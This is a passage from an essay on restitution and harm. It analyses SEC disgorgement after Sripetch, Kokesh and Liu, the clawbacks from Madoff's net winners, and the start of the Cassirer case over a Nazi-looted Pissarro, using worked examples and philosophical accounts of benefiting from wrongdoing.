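Sripetch engaged in fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 "penny stock" companies, whose shares sell at very low prices, according to the US Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Some were "pump and dump" operations, in which he and his associates obtained a company's shares, promoted the company to others, and sold promptly once the price rose. The SEC put his illicit profits at $6.6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC's Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026). He pleaded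 guilty to selling unregistered securities and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. In a separate civil action, the SEC sought over $4.1 million in disgorgement. The order he challenged was for more than $3 million, including interest, Newsday (2026) reported.

Sripetch had agreed that the court could order disgorgement, but he objected that the SEC had no evidence that investors lost money, so there were no victims to receive the money. The trial judge found that investors had lost money. The appeals court said it didn't matter whether they had, which deepened a disagreement among the federal appeals courts. On 4 June 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the SEC need not prove a financial loss.

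### Remedy or penalty

American courts have to decide whether disgorgement, the taking of a wrongful gain, is a remedy or a penalty because different rules apply to each. Penalties have their own time limit. The US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud. Penalties also lie outside "equity", the body of law that separate courts developed to give relief where ordinary legal remedies fell short. The SEC began to obtain disgorgement in the 1970s under the courts' equitable powers, when no statute mentioned it. Its authority therefore depended on disgorgement not being a punishment.

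In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement, as the SEC then used it, was a penalty. The dispute was over a five-year time limit, and $29.9 million of the gains came from outside the five years, according to Akin Gump's *Kokesh v. SEC*. The SEC argued that disgorgement only returns a wrongdoer to his position before the violation, according to Global Compliance News' *US Supreme Court Limits SEC Disgorgement* (2017). The justices unanimously disagreed. They treated a payment as a penalty if it redresses a wrong to the public rather than to an individual, and is meant to punish and deter rather than to compensate. SEC disgorgement met both conditions. Some of the money went to the US Treasury, and some orders exceeded the wrongdoer's profits. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Constraining the SEC's Enforcement Options* (2017) mentions insider traders who had to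 pay over gains that other people made from the illegal conduct.

In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court responded to these complaints by limiting disgorgement. Charles Liu and Xin Wang had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors through an immigration programme, then spent far more on marketing and salaries than they had promised and diverted some of the money to themselves. According to SCOTUSblog, the lower courts ordered them to repay nearly everything they had raised, without deducting even legitimate expenses. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that disgorgement is a permissible equitable remedy if it does not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and is awarded for victims. Courts "must deduct legitimate expenses" first, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2020).

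### What the net-profits limit leaves him with

Suppose a fraudster starts with $0.5 million, spends $0.3 million of it on office rent and brokers' fees, and takes in $1.0 million from his scheme. He ends up with $1.2 million.

| | His wealth | Compared with before the fraud | Compared with just before the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | $0.5m | | |
| After the fraud | $1.2m | $0.7m more | |
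| Court takes $0.7m (net profits) | $0.5m | The same | $0.7m less |
| Court takes $1.0m (all receipts) | $0.2m | $0.3m less | $1.0m less |

An order for $0.7 million puts him back where he started. An order for $1.0 million leaves him $0.3 million short, because he has already spent that much and gets no credit for it. The net-profits limit uses his position before the wrong as its baseline. When the Court in *Liu* spoke of restoring "the status quo", it meant this earlier position. His status quo baseline, in the sense used for Tom, is the $1.2 million he has when the order arrives. His entitlement baseline is again $0.5 million, since he would still have had his own money if he had defrauded nobody.

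Sripetch argued that if the investors had lost nothing, paying them would not restore the status quo. The US Supreme Court replied that in such a case a court "must choose between two status quos". It can return the wrongdoer to his earlier position, or let him stay ahead because the victim's finances have not changed. Courts of equity have traditionally preferred the first. The Court is unusually open about choosing a baseline, and it bases the choice on precedent rather than on a theory of harm.

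Actual orders may leave the fraudster below his starting point even when they respect the limit. If he spent $0.1 million paying people to post false tips, a court may refuse to count that as a legitimate expense and take $0.8 million. He then ends up $0.1 million below where he began, because that money is gone, like the money he spent on rent. Interest can have a similar effect. At 5 per cent a year, simple interest on $0.7 million is $0.14 million after four years. He breaks even if he invested the profits at that rate, but ends up below his starting point if he kept them in cash.

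An order that returns the fraudster exactly to his starting point shows that the court has not punished him, but it may still have harmed him. A careless driver who pays $100,000 from honest savings for a pedestrian's injuries finishes $100,000 below where he began, though nobody has punished him. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the Court's opinion in *Sripetch*, observes in a separate concurrence that compensatory damages are "not a penalty at all". A penalty can also leave a wrongdoer ahead. If our fraudster keeps his profits and pays a fine of $0.3 million, he has $0.9 million, which is more than he started with.

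Under the *Kokesh* test, whether a payment is a penalty depends on who was wronged and what the payment is for. This doesn't settle whether the payment harms the person who makes it, which depends on its effect on him. Any of the three verdicts on Tom's loss could therefore still apply to the fraudster's $0.7 million: that it does not count, that it is a setback but not a harm in Feinberg's sense, or that it is a justified harm.

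One argument that Tom loses nothing is that the bicycle he handed back had never been his. That argument is weaker here, because disgorgement usually creates a debt, which the wrongdoer can pay with any money he has. Thomas points out that the SEC has no prior ownership claim to the defendant's funds, and that neither it nor the victims can generally trace the victims' property into them. Suppose the fraudster gambles away his $0.7 million and then saves the same amount from an honest job. The order takes his savings and leaves him with $0.5 million, when without the fraud and the gambling he would have had $1.2 million. Like Tom after he sold his own bicycle, he is below his entitlement baseline and has himself to blame. He probably has no complaint, but he is giving up money he earned honestly.

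### Taking a gain when nobody lost

Damages, unlike disgorgement, depend on the victim's loss, since they normally put him where he would have been without the wrong. The US Supreme Court illustrates the difference with several old property cases. In Kentucky, a man opened a cave to tourists although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not get into the cave from his own property, but in 1936 a court awarded him a third of the profits. In Virginia, a company had the right to carry coal from one tract across a man's land, but also used its railway to carry coal from other tracts. He received $500, although he admitted that the only harm was an occasional wait while the extra coal carts went by.

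These cases show that courts have long awarded gains to people who lost nothing, but not why that is fair. The neighbour's share of the profits looks like a windfall. Common explanations are that nobody should profit from wrongdoing and that taking the profit deters others. Weinrib (2000), in *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice*, objects that both explain why the wrongdoer should lose the money but not why this plaintiff should get it. Weinrib starts instead from Aristotle's idea that a remedy undoes an injustice between two parties, so the reason for taking the money from one must also be the reason for giving it to the other.

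Property can supply such a reason. Owning a thing means having the exclusive right to profit from it, so anyone else who profits from it has something that belongs to the owner, even if the owner would have left it unused. Weinrib says that "one's rights provide the baseline for measuring injury". On this view, the neighbour's injury equals the profit on his third of the cave, even though he lost no money.

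On this account, victims are not entitled to every gain that a wrong makes possible. Suppose a factory saves $100,000 by not installing a filter, and its fumes cause a neighbour discomfort that a court values at $30,000. On Weinrib's view the factory owes $30,000, because the neighbour had a right to be free of the fumes but no right to the filter. Weinrib criticizes on the same ground a 1946 Washington decision that the Supreme Court relies on in *Sripetch*. An egg-packing business had secretly used an egg-washing machine that the plaintiff had put in storage. He had offered to sell it for $600, but the court awarded him $900, based on the cost of washing the eggs by hand. Weinrib thinks he should have received the machine's rental value, because he had a right to the machine but no right to have the eggs washed by hand.

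The account fits the cave better than it fits penny stocks. Sripetch's buyers owned the money they paid him, and he got it by deceiving them, so perhaps he dealt with their property as if it were his. But they received shares in exchange, and a buyer who resold before the price collapsed could have made money. She had a right not to be deceived, but it is less clear that this included a right to the seller's profit. Weinrib extends the account to some rights that resemble property, such as a client's right to the loyalty of a fiduciary, someone who has a duty to act in the client's interests. Sellers of penny stocks do not usually owe their buyers that loyalty.

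The Court did not have to settle this because Sripetch never disputed that he had violated his victims' legally protected interests. The US Chamber of Commerce had warned that the SEC might also seek disgorgement for breaches of securities law that do not violate any investor's interests. Weinrib's account would not support an award to investors in such a case, because the award would not vindicate any right of theirs.

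It is also uncertain whether the lucky buyer suffers a harm that could justify coercion on Mill's principle. She has no financial setback, but one can reply, as with the trespasser in the empty house, that the deception set back some other interest, such as her interest in deciding for herself what to do with her money. This reply seems more natural for her than for the owner of an unreachable piece of cave.

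Weinrib departs from *Liu* on expenses. When a trespasser digs coal from someone's land, the law that Weinrib describes lets him deduct the cost of digging if he honestly thought the coal was his, but not if he knew it wasn't. Applied to the fraudster, this would mean taking $1.0 million instead of $0.7 million. Weinrib denies that the larger award is a punishment. He argues that a deliberate trespasser who wants his expenses back is claiming a right to be repaid for an act that denied the owner's rights mattered, and the law holds him to that denial. He adds that a punishment should vary with guilt, whereas the extra amount taken here varies with how much the trespasser spent on digging.

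The last point is a good one, but a judge who wanted to punish trespassers might still find the rule useful. If Weinrib is right, though, a payment can leave a wrongdoer well below his starting point without being a penalty, and *Liu* drew the line between penalties and other payments in the wrong place. He would lose the $0.3 million whether or not the payment counts as a penalty.

### The position without the wrong

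In the worked example, the fraudster's position before the fraud was the same as the position he would have been in without it. The two would differ if he would otherwise have done something profitable with his time. The Court refers to both positions. It says that in a perfect world a remedy would put both parties in the position they "would have occupied absent the wrongful conduct", and then speaks of restoring the wrongdoer to his "prior position".

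*Loss Counterfactuals* (Teng, 2026) examines how English and Australian courts work out what position a victim would have been in without the wrong when they measure the victim's loss. According to Teng, courts generally ask what would in fact have happened, as far as the parties can prove it, so damage the victim would have suffered anyway does not count as a loss. Sometimes, however, courts "curate" the comparison by leaving out things that would have happened. In one English case, a careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which then had to be amputated. The robber's crime did not reduce what the driver owed. Teng defends leaving out other wrongs, partly because a defendant would otherwise benefit from wrongdoing.

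Teng writes about losses, but the same choices arise for gains. Here are three things the fraudster might have done instead, starting from $0.5 million.

| Without this fraud, he would have | His wealth without this fraud | Gain from this fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Done nothing | $0.5m | $0.7m |
| Sold the same shares honestly | $0.7m | $0.5m |
| Run a different fraud, just as profitable | $1.2m | Nothing |

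If courts asked only what would have happened without the fraud, a man with a second fraud ready would owe nothing for the first. That would be absurd, and Teng's reason for leaving out other wrongs fully applies to him. It is harder to decide whether courts should count what he would have made from an honest sale. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), which Teng discusses in a note, Lord Burrows of the UK Supreme Court found good reasons of principle and policy to stop a disloyal fiduciary from arguing that he would have made his profits lawfully. Under the American statute, the SEC concedes that it can take only profits causally connected to the unlawful conduct. A fraudster might argue that $0.2 million of his profit was not connected, because he would have made it anyway. A court that agreed would take $0.5 million and leave him with $0.7 million, which is more than he started with.

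Teng suggests in passing that restitution may favour comparing a person's position with the past rather than with what would otherwise have happened. That would explain why judges in disgorgement cases so readily refer to a "prior position". Comparing with the past also spares them from guessing how the fraudster would have done if he had been honest.

The entitlement baseline is itself curated, since it describes a world from which someone has removed every violation of rights, whether or not the violations would have happened. Teng doubts that the result of a curated comparison should be called a loss, and insists that each departure from what would have happened needs a justification. If the same is true of harm, then someone who measures the fraudster's loss from his entitlement baseline and gets zero has decided, perhaps for excellent reasons, not to count what the order costs him. Weinrib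 would resist this, because on his view there is no injury to measure until we know what each person has a right to. Neither was writing about whether disgorgement harms the person who pays, but their disagreement is close to the one about Tom, with Teng on the side of those who find the loss first and justify it afterwards.

### Juries and the Treasury

*Sripetch* left open whether a defendant facing disgorgement can demand a jury. The US Constitution preserves jury trial for claims at "common law" but not for those in equity. Six months after *Liu*, Congress wrote disgorgement into the securities statute, in a provision separate from the one on equitable relief. Thomas argues in his concurrence that disgorgement is now a legal remedy and requires a jury. He thinks it is closer to an old common-law claim for money than to any traditional equitable remedy, because the SEC does not have to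 trace particular property and the defendant seldom holds anything in trust for his victims.

Thomas thinks there are substantial reasons to call disgorgement a penalty, but his argument does not depend on that, because ordinary damages carry a right to a jury too. Federal appeals courts already disagree on the jury question, and Baker and Erroll (2026), in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*, expect it to return.

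The justices also left open who gets the money. The SEC says the newer provision lets the government keep the profits without connecting them to particular victims. Thomas notes that in 2024 the SEC obtained orders for $6.1 billion and returned $345 million to victims. The comparison is rough because the SEC collected less than the courts ordered. The SEC's lawyer told the justices that 88 per cent of what it collects is designated for distribution, but admitted that this money does not always reach anyone.

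The fraudster loses $0.7 million whether the money goes to the victim or to the Treasury. But Weinrib's account can't justify paying the Treasury, because it relies on the victim's right to the gain. The government could still say that it is deterring fraud, but in *Kokesh* the Supreme Court treated deterrence as a mark of a penalty. An order could therefore be a punishment even if it left the fraudster with exactly the $0.5 million he started with.

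## Madoff investors who withdrew more than they put in

Unlike Tom and Sripetch, who knew what they were doing, Bernard Madoff's customers believed he was investing their money in shares. Some took more out of his fraud than they had put in, and then faced a demand to return the difference.

Madoff, a New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He told customers that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit the risk. Chief Judge Jacobs (2011) explains in *In Re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* that Madoff never invested their money. He invented past trades, choosing favourable prices from published data, and arbitrarily credited different customers with different returns. He paid withdrawals from a single bank account that held everyone's deposits. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when new deposits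 no longer covered withdrawals. The last customer statements showed nearly $64.8 billion, most of it imaginary. Customers had lost almost $20 billion of their own money, and Madoff was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

### Counting deposits and withdrawals

A court appointed Irving Picard as trustee under the Securities Investor Protection Act, a 1970 law that protects customers of failed brokers. The Act sets aside a fund for customers, who share it in proportion to their "net equity". Net equity is normally what the broker would have owed them if it had sold their securities on the day the case began, but Madoff's customers had no securities.

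Picard therefore used the "net investment method", which subtracts a customer's cash withdrawals from their cash deposits. A "net loser", who had deposited more than he withdrew, could claim the difference. A "net winner", who had withdrawn more, could claim nothing and might have to pay something back. The law firm Herrick, in *Federal Appeals Court in New York Approves Picard's Calculation Method* (2011), called the winners "inaptly named". Some customers wanted Picard to pay them the balances on their last statements instead.

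Suppose Madoff had only two customers. A deposits $1.0 million and over the years withdraws $1.6 million. B deposits $1.0 million and withdraws nothing. Madoff spends the remaining $0.4 million, leaving nothing.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Withdrew | $1.6m | Nothing |
| Position before any repayment | $0.6m ahead | $1.0m behind |
| Position after A pays B $0.6m | Even | $0.4m behind |

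A's first $1.0 million could have been her own deposit coming back to her, but the other $0.6 million can only have been B's.

Jacobs, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld Picard's method. The deposits and withdrawals were the only true entries on the statements, and the fund was too small to pay everyone, so any payment for imaginary profits would have come out of other investors' real deposits. Jacobs wrote that if Picard had relied on the statements, "the whim of the defrauder would have controlled the process".

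The ruling allows the last statement to be used in other cases, and Jacobs expected it to be the better measure where a broker really bought securities and then stole them. In an earlier Ponzi case, a trustee had paid some customers according to their statements because they thought they were buying mutual funds that existed, and the statements matched what those funds would have earned. Madoff's statements also listed real shares, but some of the trades were at prices outside the stock exchange's range for that day. No honest broker could have produced the same results, so the statements didn't show what customers would have had without the fraud.

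### How far back Picard could go

The 2011 ruling decided who could claim on the fund. Picard had to sue the recipients to get back money Madoff had already paid out. Federal bankruptcy law let him recover payments Madoff made with intent to defraud in the two years before the collapse. New York law would have let him go back six years.

Judge Parker (2014), in *In re: Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*, ruled that Picard could not use the longer period. Congress had protected most payments connected with securities contracts from suits of this kind, so that one broker's failure would not spread through the markets. Picard replied that Madoff had never traded any securities. But the customers had signed contracts for trading in securities, and in Parker's view a contract still exists after one side breaks it. Picard also argued that letting customers keep fictitious profits would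 give legal effect to the fraud. Parker called this argument "compelling", but held that Congress had given priority to leaving past payments undisturbed.

The Second Circuit (2020) accepted that the customers before it had acted in good faith but still made them return the fictitious profits they had withdrawn in the two years before Madoff's firm collapsed. The calculation compares a customer's total deposits with her total withdrawals. If she withdrew more than she deposited, the trustee, Irving Picard, can recover the difference, but only up to the amount she withdrew in those two years.

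| A's withdrawals in the last two years | A must return |
|---|---|
| $0.8m | $0.6m |
| $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Nothing | Nothing |

Three equally innocent customers with the same totals can therefore owe quite different amounts. The protection for older payments also does not depend on innocence. According to Octus' *Second Circuit Shields $6B Madoff Redemptions from Clawback Under Bankruptcy Safe Harbor*, the same court later applied it to investors in funds that had placed their money with Madoff, even though those investors allegedly "knew or had reason to know" that the fraud had inflated the funds' values.

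By 21 August 2026, the SIPA Trustee (2026) had recovered, or had agreements to recover, about $15.485 billion. Much of this came from banks and investment funds rather than individual customers. One group of investors, led by Saul Katz, had withdrawn more than it put into some accounts and less than it put into others. In 2012 it agreed to return $162 million, and it covered most of that with payments due on the accounts that had lost money. When announcing the seventeenth distribution, the SIPA Trustee (2026) said that customers had received about 72.848 per cent of their allowed claims. They could also get up to $500,000 on each claim from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which draws on a fund that brokers pay for. BakerHostetler's *17 Years of Groundbreaking Work*, a page by Picard's lawyers, puts the total paid to customers at about $15.377 billion, including SIPC's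 advances.

### Is A a second victim?

Repaying $0.6 million leaves A with $1.0 million from her investment instead of $1.6 million. She is worse off than the day before, but no worse off than before she met Madoff. Tom's figures had the same pattern. But Tom was nobody's victim, whereas Madoff deceived A and failed to invest her money. If everyone had respected her rights, her deposit would have been in real shares all along. Suppose that an honest broker would have turned it into $1.5 million, and that her last statement showed $1.4 million on top of the $1.6 million she had withdrawn.

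| A's position compared with | Amount | After repaying, A is |
|---|---|---|
| Just before repayment | $1.6m | $0.6m worse off |
| Before her deposit | $1.0m | Even |
| An honest investment | $1.5m | $0.5m worse off |
| What Madoff told her she had made | $3.0m | $2.0m worse off |

A's entitlement baseline is what she would have had from an honest investment. Before the repayment she was only $0.1 million above it, so the other $0.5 million she repaid is a setback. Tom fell below his baseline only when an officer broke his arm or when he had sold his own bicycle. A falls below hers even when the recovery is gentle and she has spent none of the money, because the person who gave her the gain had also wronged her.

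So the entitlement baseline does not show that an innocent holder loses nothing by giving up a wrongful gain. Feinberg can still deny that the repayment harms A, but he has to rely on his condition about rights, under which A's setback is not a harm if she has no right to keep B's money.

A can fairly call herself a victim of Madoff. Nobody in the 2011 appeal suggested that any customer knew or should have known of the fraud, and Jacobs adds that most had relied on their statements for financial planning and tax, "to their terrible detriment". Courthouse News reported complaints that net winners would have to return profits they had already paid tax on. If A paid $0.15 million in tax and cannot get it back, repaying $0.6 million leaves her with $0.85 million, less than she invested.

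It doesn't follow that A is a victim of the repayment. She has a claim against Madoff because he failed to invest her money, but so does B, who also lost his deposit. If A keeps the $0.6 million, B in effect pays for the growth that Madoff owed her.

Some customers asked for a compromise, which the SEC had supported, in which Picard would adjust old deposits for inflation. The Second Circuit (2015) refused, mainly because the Act returns customers' property and doesn't insure its value. The court also reasoned that each dollar paid to early investors for inflation would reduce the principal later investors recovered.

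A might not gain much from a more generous rule. If lost growth counted in full, and an honest broker would have turned each deposit into $1.5 million, A and B would have equal claims on the $1.6 million that Madoff did not spend. Each should then get $0.8 million, so A would have to repay $0.8 million instead of $0.6 million. She does better only if her deposit is much older than his. If hers would have grown to $2.0 million and his to only $1.1 million, a proportional split gives her about $1.03 million, and she repays about $0.57 million. The net investment method is fairly favorable to A, since she recovers her whole deposit while B is still $0.4 million short.

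### What innocence changes

Several reasons for making Tom bear the loss do not apply to A. Under McMahan's principle, the loss should fall on whoever made it unavoidable, which here was Madoff. A has also done nothing to become liable to harm, so a dollar she loses should count as much as a dollar B loses. Courts justify disgorgement by saying that a wrongdoer should not profit from the wrong, but that reason does not justify taking A's money.

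Rawls's argument works a little better here, because it concerned what an interest requires and not whether anyone is to blame. A's original interest was in an honest return, which required no injustice to anybody. Her interest in keeping this $0.6 million, however, requires that B go without money Madoff took from him. But Rawls was explaining which claims people may press against just institutions, not why one victim of a fraud should pay another.

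In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Butt bases the duty to pay on what it means to condemn a wrong. People who sincerely object to an injustice should also object to its lasting effects, and it is inconsistent to exempt the effects that profit them. A presumably thinks that what Madoff did to B was terrible. One of its effects is that B is missing $1.0 million, and $0.6 million of that is in A's account. If A's only reason for keeping the money is that she would rather have it, Butt would say she isn't taking the injustice seriously.

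But people can gain from a wrong, sincerely condemn it and still seem to owe its victims nothing special. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, describe a terrorist bombing that injures several people. Two strangers, Bill and Susan, meet in the café where Bill has gone to escape the blast, and they go on to build a very profitable business together. Perhaps they should give some of their spare money to the injured, but so should other rich people. Butt could reply that giving up the business would not reverse anything the bomb did to its victims, whereas A's repayment directly reverses part of B's loss. This is a good reply, but it makes the duty depend on the link between A's gain and B's loss, not just on A's having gained from something she condemns.

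In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing* (2013), Robert Goodin argues that innocent people should give up the fruits of past wrongs, even when nobody can return them to those who suffered the wrong. On this view, A should hand over the $0.6 million even if B has died without heirs. The money could then go to some public use. This kind of argument might also support paying a fraudster's profits to the Treasury, which Weinrib's account could not.

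Barry and Wiens doubt that any such general duty exists. In one of their cases, Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives the money to Susan, who knows nothing of the theft. John later makes Bill pay him full compensation. Barry and Wiens think that Susan may now keep the money. If she had to give it up, it would be hard to say who should get it, since John has been fully compensated and only Bill, the thief, has lost money.

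### Barry and Wiens's criterion

Their own proposal is that innocent beneficiaries owe the victims a special duty if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit "sustains wrongful harm". This can happen in two ways. The beneficiary may hold a thing, or an amount of value, to which the victim has an unmet claim. Or she may have benefited through a practice or institution that violated the victim's claim on it, as when an employer's rules are rigged in her favour. People have a fairly strict duty not to contribute to harm, and in both cases she owes something because keeping the benefit helps to prolong a harm, not merely because she benefited.

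The criterion applies easily to A. She has $0.6 million that came from B's deposit, and B is still without it. If someone else covered B's entire loss, A would no longer owe B anything, though Barry and Wiens think she might then owe whoever had paid. SIPC could be that payer. If A repaid the $0.6 million, SIPC could cover the rest of B's loss by advancing $0.4 million. If A kept the money, SIPC could advance at most $0.5 million, and B would still be short $0.5 million.

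A objects that taking the money harms her, and Barry and Wiens answer that her keeping it contributes to a wrongful harm to B. They use "wrongful harm" broadly, to include the violation of a right that leaves the victim no worse off. On their view, Susan would still have to return John's stolen car even if the theft happened to lead to a meeting that changed his life for the better. Their argument concerns B, so it is compatible with a large setback to A, and they do not deny that there is one.

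A has a strong objection. Barry and Wiens allow a victim to claim stolen value from someone who received it from the thief, unless the thief was paying that person a debt. A will say that this exception applies to her because Madoff took her money and promised to invest it, so he owed her a return, and he paid it. On her argument, B has no better claim to that payment than B would have to an electrician's fee if Madoff had used the same account to pay for rewiring his office.

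The customers in the 2020 case made much the same argument. Bankruptcy law lets recipients keep a payment they took in good faith and "for value", and value includes settling a debt. The Second Circuit answered that invented entries on a statement did not give customers a property right to profits nobody had earned. It added that even if they had a claim under their contracts, the Act puts the return of customers' deposits ahead of other debts.

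The priority for deposits is a statutory rule, which alone would not persuade someone who thought the statute unfair, but there is also a moral case for it. A's objection has some merit, because Madoff did owe her compensation for lost growth. But he had no right to pay that debt with B's deposit, which he held to invest for B. The electrician, like a buyer who pays full price for a stolen painting, has given something in exchange, whereas A has given only her deposit, which she has already got back.

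In the real scheme, unlike the example, thousands of customers paid into one account, and no one could say whose deposit had funded whose withdrawal, so the claim has to belong to the net losers as a group. That seems a small extension of the criterion, since every fictitious profit paid out came from somebody's deposit.

A more general worry is that the criterion depends heavily on which claims people have. Barry and Wiens discuss two candidates for a job, Wanda and Brent. A thief who knows nothing about the job steals Wanda's car, so she misses her interview and Brent is hired. Wanda had no claim to the job itself, but Barry and Wiens suggest that she had a claim not to be obstructed in taking part in a fair process, so Brent should at least be willing to go through a new round of interviews. A critic could object that, with enough claims of this sort, the criterion can be made to give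 almost any answer. The objection is reasonable in Wanda's case, but B's claim to his own deposit is about as clear as a claim can be.

### When the money is already spent

Suppose A believed her account statements and spent $0.2 million of her profits on a cruise that she would not have taken without them. She has $1.4 million left. If she repays $0.6 million, she will have $0.8 million, less than she had before she invested with Madoff.

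English law gives people in this position a defence called "change of position", which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, first recognized in 1991. In *Lipkin Gorman (a firm) v. Karpnale Ltd*, Lord Goff (1991) describes how Norman Cass, a partner in a firm of solicitors, could draw on the firm's client account with his signature alone. Cass, a compulsive gambler, stole money from the account and took it to the casino at the Playboy Club in London. The firm sued the club.

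According to Lord Templeman, Cass stole £222,908 that the firm could not recover from him, staked £561,014 at the club and won £378,294. After some adjustments, the club finished about £174,700 ahead. Repaying everything he stole would have left it about £48,000 worse off than if he had never gambled there. According to the encyclopedia article *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale Ltd*, the judges took account of the winnings the club had paid him and limited its liability to £150,960. This was the part of the stolen money that the club had won. The judges deliberately left the limits of the defence to later cases.

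Barry and Wiens describe the defence in terms of planning. Someone who innocently receives a car may arrange her life around it, so that paying back its value would leave her worse off than if she had never had it. The owner's claim against her then weakens and may disappear. A recipient who even suspected that something was wrong cannot use this defence, which is why Tom does not have it when he sells his own bicycle.

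Repayment harms the recipient if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without the gain, which may differ from how she was before it. If A had spent the $0.2 million on rent and groceries that she would otherwise have paid for from her savings, her savings would now be $0.2 million higher than without the gain, and repaying in full would leave her no worse off. The cruise is different because she would not have taken it without the money.

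| A repays | A is left with | B is still short by |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6m, with no allowance for the cruise | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| $0.5m, sharing the cost of the cruise | $0.9m | $0.5m |
| $0.4m, with full allowance for the cruise | $1.0m | $0.6m |

Even a full allowance may be too generous, because A did have the cruise. Barry and Wiens adapt an example of Butt's in which you have saved $2,000 to repave your driveway. Your neighbour's enemy swaps the house numbers, so the contractor your neighbour has paid repaves your driveway instead. A note tells you the work is a gift from a friend, and you spend your savings on a holiday. Barry and Wiens think it would be wrong for your neighbour to bear the whole loss. You could split it equally or, as Butt suggests, pay what you would have been willing to pay for the driveway. If that would leave you worse off than if nobody had touched your driveway,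 you could pay what the holiday would have been worth to you had you already spent $2,000 on the paving. On this last approach, if the cruise was worth $0.05 million to A, she should repay $0.45 million. She then has $0.95 million and has had a cruise worth the other $0.05 million to her.

Other ways of relying on Madoff's statements are harder to deal with. Suppose A gave up a good job at 55 because her statement showed another $1.4 million. Losing that job may be the worst thing the fraud did to her, but she relied on a balance that never existed, not on the money she withdrew. She would have lost that balance in December 2008 even if Picard had never asked her to repay anything. Her lost salary is a reason to reduce the repayment only if she gave up the job because of the $0.6 million she had actually received.

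American bankruptcy law is stricter with A than the English defence would be. It protects an innocent recipient only to the extent that she gave value for the payment, and spending the money on a cruise gives no value to Madoff's other customers. In *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*, Picard says that he ran a "Hardship Program" for customers who could not easily return the excess, and that he used his discretion case by case. This may have spared some of them, but it did not give them a right to be spared, as a defence would.

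Judges who allow the defence accept that restitution can leave an innocent person with a loss serious enough to reduce what the victim gets back. But they make no allowance for the $0.4 million of profit A still has, although losing it makes her worse off than she was the day before. This fits equally well with the view that losing a wrongful gain isn't a harm and the view that it is a harm justified by B's claim. The defence also offers little support for measuring A's loss from her entitlement baseline. An honest investment would have given her $1.5 million, but the defence only keeps her from falling below the $1.0 million she would have had without the $0.6 million gain.

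The defence also takes no account of what B did. He too may have believed his statements and paid for a family cruise from other savings because he thought his $1.0 million was safe. Every dollar that a judge allows A for her cruise then comes from B, who is also paying for his own. If the purpose of the defence were to spare people hardship, the judge would have to compare A's hardship with B's. The defence makes more sense if B was only ever entitled to claim from an innocent person what she had gained from his money and still had.

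## A museum holding a painting taken under the Nazis: the Cassirer case

Madoff's net winners had already got their deposits back and gave nothing else for their fictitious profits. The Thyssen-Bornemisza museum in Madrid, by contrast, paid for its painting, Camille Pissarro's *Rue Saint-Honoré, après-midi, effet de pluie* (1897). The Nazis had taken it from Lilly Cassirer Neubauer in 1939, and her family wants it back.

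### From Berlin to Madrid

Paul Cassirer, a member of a prominent German Jewish family, bought the painting in 1900, and Lilly inherited it in 1926. *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (Bea, 2024) describes how she lost it. Jakob Scheidwimmer, an art dealer acting for the Nazi government, refused to let her take it out of Germany. To get an exit visa, she had to sell it to him for 900 Reichsmarks, then about $360, and the money went into an account she could not use. Scheidwimmer next forced another Jewish collector, Julius Sulzbacher, to trade three German paintings for it. The Gestapo then confiscated it, and in 1943 an unknown buyer paid 95,000 Reichsmarks for it at a Berlin auction.

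After the war Lilly claimed the painting back, and in 1954 an American restitution court in Germany confirmed that she owned it. But she believed it was lost or destroyed, and in 1958 she accepted its agreed value, 120,000 Deutschmarks, from West Germany. Of that sum, 14,000 went to Sulzbacher's heir.

By then the painting was hanging in a private house in St. Louis. Information about the later sales comes mostly from the 2019 findings of the trial judge, John Walter. The family's lawyers, Boies, Barrett and colleagues (2024), reprint those findings in their *Supplemental Appendix*.

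| Year | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Sidney Brody, Los Angeles | $14,850 |
| 1952 | Sydney Schoenberg, St. Louis | $16,500 |
| 1976 | Baron Hans Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza, Switzerland | $300,000, including a $25,000 commission |
| 1993 | The museum's foundation, Madrid | Part of $350 million for 775 works |

The Spanish state, which controls the foundation, paid for the last purchase. *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation (9th Cir.)* (Baylis, 2024) puts the painting's value at $30 million.

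Claude Cassirer, Lilly's heir, had moved to California in 1980. He learned in 2000 that the painting was in Madrid, asked for it in 2001, and sued in Los Angeles in 2005 after Spain and the foundation refused. He died in 2010, and his son David is among those who have continued the case.

### Two rules about stolen goods

Under US common law, which California follows, a thief cannot pass on good title because he has none. Neither can anyone who buys from him, however honest they are and however much they pay. Scheidwimmer never owned the painting, so under this rule neither did Schoenberg, the Baron or the museum.

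Under Spanish law, a person can become the owner of something through long possession, even if the seller had no title to give. This is called acquisitive prescription, or adverse possession. Article 1955 of the Spanish Civil Code makes someone who possesses a movable thing without interruption its owner after three years in good faith, or six years even without good faith. Article 1956 lengthens the period for the thief and for accomplices and accessories, including people who knowingly receive stolen goods. The museum bought the painting in June 1993, so under the three-year rule it became the owner in 1996, four years before Claude found out where the painting was.

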